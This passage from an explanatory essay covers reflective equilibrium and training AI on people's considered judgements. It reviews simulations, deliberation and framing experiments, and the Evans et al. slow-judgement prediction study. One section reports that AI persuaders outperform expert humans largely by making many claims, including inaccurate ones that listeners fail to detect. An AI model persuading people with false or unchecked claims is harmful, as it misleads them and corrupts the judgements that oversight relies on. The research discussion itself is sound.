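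The result changes if she can sometimes see a flaw herself. Let $c$ be the probability that she inspects the plan, finds a real flaw and rejects it regardless of $J$. Otherwise she follows the majority as before, so $p$ becomes $(1-c)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$. An equilibrium other than $p = 0$ requires $(1-c)(3p - 2p^2) = 1$. Since $3p - 2p^2$ is at most $9/8$, no such equilibrium exists when $c$ is greater than $1/9$. A person who finds the flaw more than one time in nine therefore ends up rejecting the plan from any starting point. She might find the flaw that often in the plan with the misread standard error. For the intricate plan, $c$ is zero, so confident acceptance remains a stable equilibrium.

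Christiano wanted reflection to involve more than taking a majority. To find out whether White can win a chess position, for example, the person can ask $J$ about each position White could reach in one move. She can recognise checkmate without help, so correct answers spread backwards from the end of the game. Moral and practical questions have fewer such endpoints, but Christiano hoped that considering every intermediate question would still help a lot.

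He also gave reasons for doubt. A four-year-old with access to his own equilibrium judgements would still play terrible chess, and adults may be in a similar position on harder questions. Christiano thought there was a good chance that they are not, partly because adults know to ask how they should approach a question. More alarmingly, there could be an answer that causes anyone who reads it to give that same answer to whatever they are considering. If $J$ gave this answer to everything, $J$ would be in equilibrium. Christiano hoped that careful scrutiny removes errors faster than it introduces them, much as $c$ has to be large enough in the example above.

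Christiano proposed building $J$ from a very powerful prediction program. The program would usually just predict the person's answer, but 1% of the time the person would work out an answer with the program's help and add it to the training record. If the training questions were random, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and the program could score extremely well while getting every meaningful question wrong. He therefore wanted to train it on the kinds of questions $J$ would receive from people and the program. Amplification, a method for extending human deliberation with AI assistance, approximates $J$ with less powerful systems.

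### What simulated deliberators do

Researchers have also run the back-and-forth between principles and judgements on computers. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, modelled a person who accepts some sentences from a fixed pool, which they call her commitments, and who holds a theory, which is a set of principles from the same pool. Fixed logical relations hold between the sentences. The model scores each combination of commitments $C$ and theory $T$, given the initial commitments $C_0$:

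$$Z = \alpha_A\, A(C,T) + \alpha_S\, S(T) + \alpha_F\, F(C \mid C_0)$$

Here $A$ (account) measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. $S$ (systematicity) is higher for theories that derive many sentences from few principles. $F$ (faithfulness) falls when the person abandons initial commitments, but adding new ones does not lower it. The weights $\alpha_A$, $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_F$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The simulated person picks the best-scoring theory for her current commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Every run stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

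One of their examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. A person who initially accepts sentences 3 to 7 can organise most of them under sentence 1 or sentence 2, but not both, since these contradict each other. The two resulting states score equally well, and a random choice during the run decides between them. If she initially rejects sentence 6, the tie disappears and she settles on sentence 1 as her principle.

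Beisbart and colleagues then ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs, the final state had the highest possible score for its starting point. In 75% of those, the theory also implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they kept the four example starting points and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the simple back-and-forth usually finds a best state by the model's standard. These percentages do not show how often people with different starting points would agree, or whether what they agreed on would be true.

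The results may also be hard to generalise. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. The models' behaviour depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

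*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) studies agreement between people. In its informal example, someone thinks average well-being should be maximised, meets an argument that eugenics would maximise it, and finds the conclusion plainly wrong. She can ignore her intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly she applies it. Two people who start with the same views can choose differently without either misusing the method, and each choice affects how they handle later cases.

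In their simulation, a case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. With five features there are 128 non-trivial equilibria, so two agents who each reached one at random would match less than 1% of the time. Each simulated group had ten agents, and every agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. When the agents started with diverse principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average.

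Agreement became common only when the agents shared a great deal, including their first principle, the order of cases and their habits for resolving conflicts. Agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each conflict between an intuition and the principle gave them another chance to choose differently. Making the intuitions track a common feature of the cases helped only when the agents had intuitions about few cases.

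This is strong evidence that the method leaves room for *path dependence*, in which the result depends on the order of cases or on choices made along the way. It is weaker evidence about how much path dependence real people would show. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simplified the model by not letting agents reopen a case they had accepted or rejected, to ensure that each agent reached an equilibrium. Real people can reverse an early verdict. They can also talk to each other, which the agents could not do, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would produce agreement much faster. They mention legal precedent as an existing way of coordinating judgements, but precedent would make judges agree on a mistaken ruling as readily as on a sound one.

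Letting people reopen cases could also keep them from settling on a position. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out that someone who keeps reviewing old arguments might wander among several positions forever. One response is to repeat the deliberation with the cases in a different order. If the verdict on a plan changes, it depended on the order, but an unchanged verdict may still be wrong because every run could share the same mistake.

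### Bad starting points and conservatism

A person could apply the method without error to cruel starting judgements and arrive at consistent, cruel principles. Rawls's conditions do not rule this out, since someone calm, informed and disinterested can still be badly mistaken and very confident. Kelly and McGrath proposed starting only from beliefs that a person is justified in holding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method largely reject such constraints because they think reflection itself should settle which beliefs are justified.

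Defenders can also reply, as Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, that the method requires more than a coherent position. In the wide version, cruel principles also have to survive rival principles, counterarguments and what is known about psychology and society. This is a good reply when the cruelty depends on a false belief, such as the belief that its victims feel little pain. It is less convincing when the person knows the facts and doesn't care, unless another of their judgements conflicts with the cruelty.

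Rawls allowed people to discard judgements they make hesitantly. The Stanford entry describes a person with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in those judgements. If this person discards them, the principles that might have changed their mind lose their only support. A learner that kept only confident human verdicts could make the same mistake, because hesitant verdicts may be the only sign that a confident majority is wrong.

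Richard Brandt objected that the method is too conservative because people's final views stay too close to their initial ones. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight is given to faithfulness to the initial views. DePaul defended a radical version in which initial judgements have no priority, so a person may undergo something like a moral conversion. Rawls also treated even firm convictions as only provisionally fixed. Catherine Elgin gives initially credible commitments a weak presumption in their favour, because people can make almost any set of beliefs coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit.

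Elgin's worry shows that reducing conservatism, by giving less weight to starting judgements, makes it easier to abandon good judgements for the sake of a tidy theory as well as to escape bad ones. The right weight depends on how reliable the starting judgements are. People can estimate this reliability where they can check some of their judgements independently. For cases they cannot check, they would have to carry over an estimate from cases they can, as in the familiarity proposal.

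### Applying the method to language models

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares the method with how developers already train large language models. The text a model first learns from corresponds to a broad set of unrefined intuitions. Human demonstrations and preference comparisons correspond to considered judgements, and repeated critique and revision to the search for equilibrium. Red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, tests whether the result is stable. It can lead developers to reinterpret the model's *constitution*, a written list of principles for its behaviour.

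The analogy helps show which parts of training could correct each other, but it may make the human data seem more carefully considered than they are. A comparison that a rater makes in a few seconds is an initial judgement, even if developers use it late in training. Training resembles reflective equilibrium only if someone is willing to change the principles when they conflict with convincing judgements.

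Two recent techniques with "reflect" in their names leave this part out. *Reflect* (2026) has a model answer a prompt, reason about whether the answer conforms to a given constitution, and revise it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to do this reasoning in a single pass. On principles absent from training, its five models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of pairwise comparisons against a baseline of putting the principles in the model's standing instructions. This is good evidence that models can learn to follow unfamiliar principles. But both techniques revise only the answers, not the principles, so a model that conformed perfectly to a mistaken principle would do well on this test.

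Neuman (2026), in the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could support the full, wide version of reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, finding inconsistent judgements, producing counterexamples and restating a conflict from several points of view. Neuman warns that they might also write polished reconciliations of positions that still conflict. A person who accepted one would wrongly believe she had reached equilibrium.

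Another approach has the model bring its own answers into agreement. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect this explicitly to reflective equilibrium. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones. In an idealised model, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard is the likelier answer for burgers taken alone, at 0.35 against 0.3, because it also goes with other sauces on fries. Mayonnaise on both is nevertheless the more coherent pair. To search for coherent sets, their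 algorithm repeatedly picks one question and samples a new answer to it in light of all the other current answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring coherent answers can improve accuracy, and explain when it should. The model's initial probabilities must closely approximate the process that generates correct answers, and the guarantee weakens as the correct answers become less probable under the model. The proof also assumes some correctly labelled examples, drawn at random from all the questions at issue. Nobody can supply such labels for uncheckable cases, so the guarantee does not extend to them. If a mistake is common in the text the model learned from, answers that repeat it may well be more coherent than answers that correct it.

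## What deliberation does to human judgements

The familiarity proposal treats the reversal of a judgement as a correction, but a reversal is a correction only if the earlier judgement was wrong and the later one is right.

The plan with the misread figure is easy to classify because anyone can check the figure in the earlier paper. Many reversals can't be checked this way, especially those about values. The learner then has to decide how much weight to give each reversal based on the information it has about the cause.

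### Why verdicts change

Suppose a reader at the laboratory has accepted a plan and later rejects it. Several things could have happened in between:

| Cause | Example | Is the change evidence about the correct verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | She learns that the drug damaged the kidneys in an earlier trial | Yes, if the fact is true and nobody picked it to mislead her |
| Detected inference error | She finds the misread standard error | Yes, and other people can check it |
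| Newly noticed consideration | She realises that participants could not easily withdraw | Usually, though she may now give it too much weight |
| Social pressure | Everyone else in the meeting has rejected the plan | Only if the others had reasons and reached them independently |
| Persuasion | A colleague argues forcefully against the plan | Only if good arguments are easier to find for the correct side |
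| Fatigue | It is her fortieth plan of the day | No |

Real reversals often mix these causes. The forceful colleague may also point out a real flaw.

A reversal is evidence of a mistake to the extent that reversals happen more often after wrong verdicts than after right ones. Bayes' rule expresses this exactly. If "wrong" and "right" describe the initial verdict, then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reversal})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reversal})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{reversal} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{reversal} \mid \text{right})}$$

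Imagine the reader accepts 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed. If she spends a day checking each one, she might reject 12 of the flawed plans and 4 of the sound ones, so 75% of her 16 reversals are corrections. Now suppose she instead spends each day with a colleague who opposes every plan and talks her out of 8 flawed plans and 32 sound ones. Only 8 of these 40 reversals are corrections, so a learner that treated them all as corrections would be wrong 80% of the time. The share of flawed plans among those she rejects is 20%, the same as among the plans she started with, so her reversals don't help her tell which plans are flawed.

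### Questions with known answers

Measuring how often deliberation corrects people requires questions with known correct answers. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' predictions and how often each expert had been right before.

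If the experts are independent, probability theory determines the better choice. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time favours stock A, while two experts who are right 70% and 65% of the time favour stock B. The first expert's judgement gives odds of 4 to 1 for A. The other two judgements together give odds of about 4.3 to 1 for B (0.7/0.3 × 0.65/0.35), so B is the slightly better choice.

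The researchers told 67 participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and 61 to take their time. The intuitive group spent an average of 5.6 seconds on each choice and chose correctly 87% of the time, while the deliberate group spent 9.2 seconds and chose correctly 91% of the time. The difference in accuracy was half a standard deviation between people, and the deliberate group made nearly a third fewer mistakes. So even a few more seconds of deliberation can correct people's judgements.

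Forst and Glöckner also modelled how participants made their choices. Most people in both groups seemed to weigh all the predictions together, and there was no sign that deliberation made them switch strategies. If they kept the same strategy, the extra seconds mainly helped them apply it more carefully and would not have corrected errors in the strategy itself. That would be a problem for the familiarity proposal, which extrapolates from the errors that deliberation removes.

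### Moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so researchers usually measure whether reflection moves people towards *utilitarian* judgements, in which harm to one person is acceptable if it prevents greater harm to others.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* that deliberation can change moral judgements. In one experiment, people who first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong, gave more utilitarian answers to the moral dilemmas that followed. In another, people read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strength of the argument affected people's judgements more when they had time to think about it.

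Later experiments did not reproduce the finding about arguments. It would have been especially valuable to a learner, because if time to think makes people respond to good arguments and ignore bad ones, their changes of mind contain information about which arguments are good. An article with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), describes two replications with Czech students, who had either two minutes to reflect on the argument or no time. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made a difference. Among 717, the strength of the argument had a very small effect, which did not depend on whether they had time to reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two more failed attempts. In one, people who saw the maths problems first were no more utilitarian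 than anyone else.

Other experiments differ even in the direction of the effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the 543 people who answered under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, and the 559 who answered after a delay did so for 45.3%. The difference is not statistically significant. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the rate of utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% for intuitive answers to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion.

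The effect of reflection on moral judgement may depend on the kind of reflection. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who do well on reflective arithmetic problems tend to be more utilitarian. Doing well on logical problems predicted both utilitarian tendencies and *deontological* ones, which favour keeping to moral rules. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms. Their sensitivity to consequences did not change, according to a summary by Kara-Yakoubian (2025), *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence linking reflection to utilitarian judgement is much less consistent than researchers' selective citations suggest.

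A learner trained on the 2012 experiment with the maths problems would infer that people's quick verdicts are too strict about harming one person to save others, while one trained on *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* would infer that they are too lenient. Even if every experiment had found the same shift, that would not show which verdicts are correct, since people who have thought about utilitarianism for decades disagree about whether it is true.

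### Order and wording

Researchers can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If people judge the same case differently depending on which of two scenarios they read first, at least some of them are responding to something other than the case.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether training, expertise and reflection protect people from bias. They recruited 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy and 921 in other subjects. In each scenario, a runaway boxcar threatens five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Everyone saw Switch and one of the other two, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good)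 to 7 (extremely bad).

The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario.

On average, people rated Switch 3.2 if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it after Push or Drop. The share who rated Push and Switch as equally bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Reflection did change people's verdicts. Only 39% of the reflective participants gave both scenarios the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the scenarios influenced the reflective participants about as much as it influenced the others. It also influenced philosophers about as much as non-philosophers, including those philosophers who claimed expertise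 on these dilemmas or said they already had a stable opinion. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 of them for certain, or one with a 1 in 4 chance of saving everyone and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. On the first such problem they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described how many would die. Because the wording was randomly assigned, this suggests that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording.

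The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be reasonable, because people could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect on the next problem. Instead, answers to that problem moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had anchored them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allowed that the choices might be rational for some other reason.

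Developers could use effects like these to find mistakes that deliberation doesn't remove, so the error model wouldn't have to depend on reversals alone.

The choice of examples can also influence people's principles. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. People who adjust their principles to fit their judgements, as reflective equilibrium requires, may therefore adopt principles that depend on which examples they happened to see, which resembles the path dependence in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations.

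In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether reflection shifts people's judgements at all on questions where most philosophers agree. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time. Most philosophers say she does not know the time, while other people are divided. The researchers tried to induce reflection by making participants wait 40 seconds, promising double pay for the "right" answer, telling participants they would have to explain their answers, or setting a maths puzzle beforehand.

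Among 179 participants, none of these methods made a detectable difference. In a follow-up with 264, the promise of double pay made people less likely to agree with philosophers. In a further experiment, 385 participants considered a student who gives the right date for a queen's death without feeling sure of it, and again the four methods had no detectable effect. People who took longer to answer about Wanda didn't answer differently either. The first experiment could have missed a small effect, and these questions are about knowledge, not morality. Still, a minute of extra thought does not seem to produce the agreement found among philosophers.

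One possible explanation is that such methods don't make people reflect very much. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, noted growing concerns about this and compared five methods in an experiment with 1,748 people. Another possible explanation is that useful reflection takes more than time. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whom Kneer and colleagues discuss, thinks it requires a dialogue in which someone varies the examples and draws out the implications of each answer.

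A reader who spends a day tracing a plan's figures to their sources compares the plan with documents that could contradict it. If she then reverses her judgement, the experiments on order and intuition give little reason to doubt the reversal. They give more reason to doubt a reversal that comes from spending another minute on the same text, including when it appears in a dataset that pairs people's fast judgements with slower ones.

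### Persuasion without correction

A conversation can involve both the dialogue Kauppinen recommends and the pressure of the insistent colleague. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) measured how much conversations persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat about a neutral topic.

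| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the proposals themselves, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Participants who could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children also gave about 15 pence more on average after talking to an AI system than after talking to a professional canvasser.

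The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speeds and message lengths, they made about 12 and were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. A comparison of 13 averages can't show that the claims caused the shifts, but the experiment that limited the AI systems supports that explanation.

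Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely with changes of opinion.

By the test in Bayes' rule, this is a bad sign. If false claims move people about as well as true ones, a persuader can probably reverse a correct verdict nearly as easily as a mistaken one. True information may still have corrected some participants, but the experiments had no answer key to show how many. A learner that saw only the ratings before and after each conversation would treat every shift as an improvement, and so would favour whichever proposals the debaters had thought easiest to argue for.

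Most of the effect had also disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift caused by the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. A person's considered judgement can therefore depend heavily on when someone asks for it. The original changes weren't necessarily mistakes, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

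### Agreement between people

If deliberation led people towards correct verdicts, those who deliberated for long enough should increasingly agree. Philosophers have had longer to deliberate than most people, but they still disagreed in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, where about 60% thought it worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect.

Discussion can shift people's average judgement without reducing how much their judgements vary. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the standard deviation of participants' scores was 1.24 for intuitive answers and 1.15 after deliberation, and it stayed at 1.15 after group discussion, although the average shifted again. These figures pool all participants, so people could still have agreed within each discussion group.

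Deliberative polls study discussion on a larger scale. The organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A well-known example is America in One Room, held in the United States in 2019. A comparison group that stays at home can show whether the event changed people's opinions, but not whether the facts, the arguments or the contact with other participants caused the change, because participants get all three together. To separate these effects, organisers could give some people only the briefing materials and have others discuss the issues without them.

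People who disagree about a verdict might still agree on how to reach one. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested this in *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, a survey for the 2022 AI Safety Camp. They presented seven mechanisms to roughly 1,000 US workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk and asked, for each mechanism, whether a good social policy is one that results from it. The mechanisms were democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and a debate between well-intentioned experts.

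The respondents disagreed strongly on moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. On average, though, they approved of all seven mechanisms, and more so in an imagined future society where everyone is well-meaning, highly educated and much smarter than anyone today. Their approval fell when they had to assume the mechanism would reach the opposite of their own view, and fell further when that view was about abortion. Even then, they approved on balance of every mechanism except friends and family.

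Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people would defer to such a process. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and these respondents were not representative of the country. Most also expected each mechanism to move towards their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. It is also much easier to accept an imagined defeat in a survey than a real one.

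People's approval of a mechanism also doesn't show that its decisions are correct. Democracy was the respondents' overall favourite, but a vote and a policy of maximising happiness could lead to opposite decisions about the same plan, and people who approve of both would have to choose between them.

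## Learning to predict considered judgements

Developers can train a system on considered judgements without first settling which of them are correct. The system learns to predict what a person would conclude after deliberating, and developers can then apply it to cases that nobody has time to study. If a program could predict the verdict a reader would reach after a day of checking, the laboratory's staff could screen hundreds of plans and spend their time on the doubtful ones.

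But a reader who needs a day for each plan produces only a couple of hundred examples a year, and machine learning usually needs many more. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, proposed collecting a few slow judgements along with many fast ones, which take little time and are often evidence of what the slow ones would be. The research organisation Ought, which ran the project with researchers at Oxford, describes it in *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a simplified test of *distillation*, which means training a fast system to predict judgements that took people a lot of work.

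### How verdicts become training data

Evans and colleagues write $h(q, u, t)$ for the probability that person $u$ gives to statement $q$ at time $t$, where $t$ is 0 for a fast judgement, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. If $q$ is "this plan is sound", a reader's judgements of the laboratory's three plans might look like this:

| Plan | $h(q,u,0)$ | $h(q,u,1)$ | $h(q,u,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
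| No comparison group | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Misread figure | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Intricate interaction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The learner outputs a prediction $\hat h(q, u, 2)$ of the slow judgement. Its loss is the mean squared error over a test set $T$ of question-person pairs:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\left[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\right]^2$$

The learner can train on judgements of all three speeds, but only the slow ones count towards this loss. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a learner that predicts 0.9 for the intricate plan makes no error.

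The researchers chose this target deliberately. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans explained that the judgements of ultimate interest depend on preferences and so are not objectively true or false. He also warned against training only on easily collected signals such as quick judgements or advertising revenue. A system that maximises these signals may at first do well by the standard of slow judgements, but it will eventually diverge from that standard.

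Disagreement between people limits how low the loss can go. Suppose eight readers out of ten give a plan 0.9 after a day's work and the other two give it 0.1. If the learner can't tell the two kinds of reader apart, its best prediction is the average, 0.74. Its expected squared error is then $0.8 \times 0.16^2 + 0.2 \times 0.64^2$, or about 0.10. It can do better only by learning which readers are likely to object.

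### The 2018 experiment

The researchers wanted questions on which a quick guess is informative but more time helps, so they designed two tasks. One used *Fermi estimates*, which are rough calculations from general knowledge. Participants judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. They were not allowed to look anything up. In the other task, they judged whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true, and this time they could search the web. The researchers treated the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact as the correct answers.

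Participants had 15 seconds to enter a probability for a Fermi question, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. For a political statement, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media because they had struggled to find a payment scheme that made online workers try hard without looking up the Fermi answers. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements, covering 2,379 Fermi questions and 1,769 political statements. The median participant in each task answered only five questions.

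The dataset contained a slow judgement for every fast one. To imitate a project with few slow judgements, the researchers hid ("masked") many of them from the learner. Heavy masking removed both the medium and the slow judgement for 90% of question-person pairs and only the slow one for another 7%, which left fewer than 200 slow judgements of Fermi questions. Light masking left about 10% of the slow judgements.

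Most of the algorithms came from *collaborative filtering*, which uses the ratings of similar people to predict how someone will rate a film. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method predicts a judgement from the most similar cases. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each person and each question with a few numbers and combines them to predict a judgement. The researchers applied both methods by treating each person at each speed as a separate person. They also tried two neural networks, one of which modelled judgements as changing linearly over time. A hierarchical Bayesian regression pooled everyone's judgements of a question and modelled how they changed over time, without using the question's wording or the person's identity.

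| Method | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Political, no masking | Political, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural network | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

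The best result on the Fermi questions, 0.098, corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. On the political statements, no method reduced the error by more than about a tenth.

Heavy masking raised the regression's error on Fermi questions to 0.114, so the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over the 50% prediction with about 3% of the slow labels. This mildly supports collecting mostly fast judgements. But the researchers did not report a run on the remaining slow labels alone, which would have shown how much the fast ones contributed. They also drew the test set at random, so the same people and questions could appear in the training data. The regression would have no data about a question that nobody had answered, so these figures are weak evidence about new questions.

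### Predicting people and knowing the answer

The researchers also scored two predictors that had access to the correct answers. One assumed everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence. Its error was 0.216 on the Fermi questions and 0.242 on the political statements, much worse than always predicting 50%.

These two numbers also measure how good the slow judgements were, since the squared difference between a judgement and the truth is the same whichever of them is the prediction. A participant who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Let $a$ be the probability that a participant gives to the correct answer. Then

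$$(1-a)^2 = 0.25 - (a - 0.5) + (a-0.5)^2$$

On the Fermi questions, the left side averages 0.216 and the last term, which is the error of always predicting 50%, averages 0.138. The average of $a$ is therefore about 0.67. The same calculation gives roughly 0.65 for the political statements. Even with all the time allowed, participants leaned only moderately towards the right answer.

The second predictor used the average probability that people gave to true statements and the average they gave to false ones. On the political statements its error was 0.112, lower than any of the learners'. On the Fermi questions its error was 0.111, higher than the 0.098 of the unmasked regression, which had no access to the correct answers. Knowing what other people had said was therefore more useful than knowing the correct answer for predicting someone's considered judgement of a Fermi question.

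### Why the learners did poorly

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea, partly because the fast and slow judgements were too similar. The slow judgements were more accurate, but by less than they had expected.

In the pilot study in Evans's slides, which used paid participants and different time limits, people rarely changed sides. Between the first and second periods, participants crossed 50% in either direction on 13% of Fermi questions and 12% of political ones. Between the third and fourth periods, the figures were 6% and 5%. On the political statements, participants' confidence also grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise with more time. The rarity of reversals is a practical problem for the familiarity proposal, because reversals are its main data and most of the judgements that researchers pay for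 contain none.

Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. Each person gave so few answers that the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good at the task. Collaborative filtering relies on such differences, which may be why a method that ignored who gave each answer did as well as any other.

There were also too few questions for an algorithm to learn from the wording alone which ones people would find easy, hard or misleading. The researchers suggested collecting far more questions, more answers per person, and responses that contain more information than a single probability. They also suggested choosing tasks in which each extra bit of research improves the answer a little. They had begun a task of this kind, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper would be for their own work, but volunteers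 supplied too little data.

The problem with the wording of questions is the one that language models have changed most. In 2018 the researchers tried several language models and found it difficult to train them on so few questions without *overfitting*, or fitting accidents of the training data. Current models have learned from vast amounts of text. They can work through a Fermi estimate or look for evidence about a political claim, and can make some use of a few examples of one person's judgements. This should help a predictor with questions that nobody has answered. But the Fermi results suggest that a model would predict people rather poorly if it simply solved the questions without also predicting where people go wrong.

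Better models do not solve the other two problems, which come from how the researchers collected the data. The data and code are still available in the repository *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so anyone could repeat the test with a current model. However, a good score on the political statements would be hard to interpret, because the model's training data might have included the fact-checkers' verdicts.

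### Recording which values people find wiser

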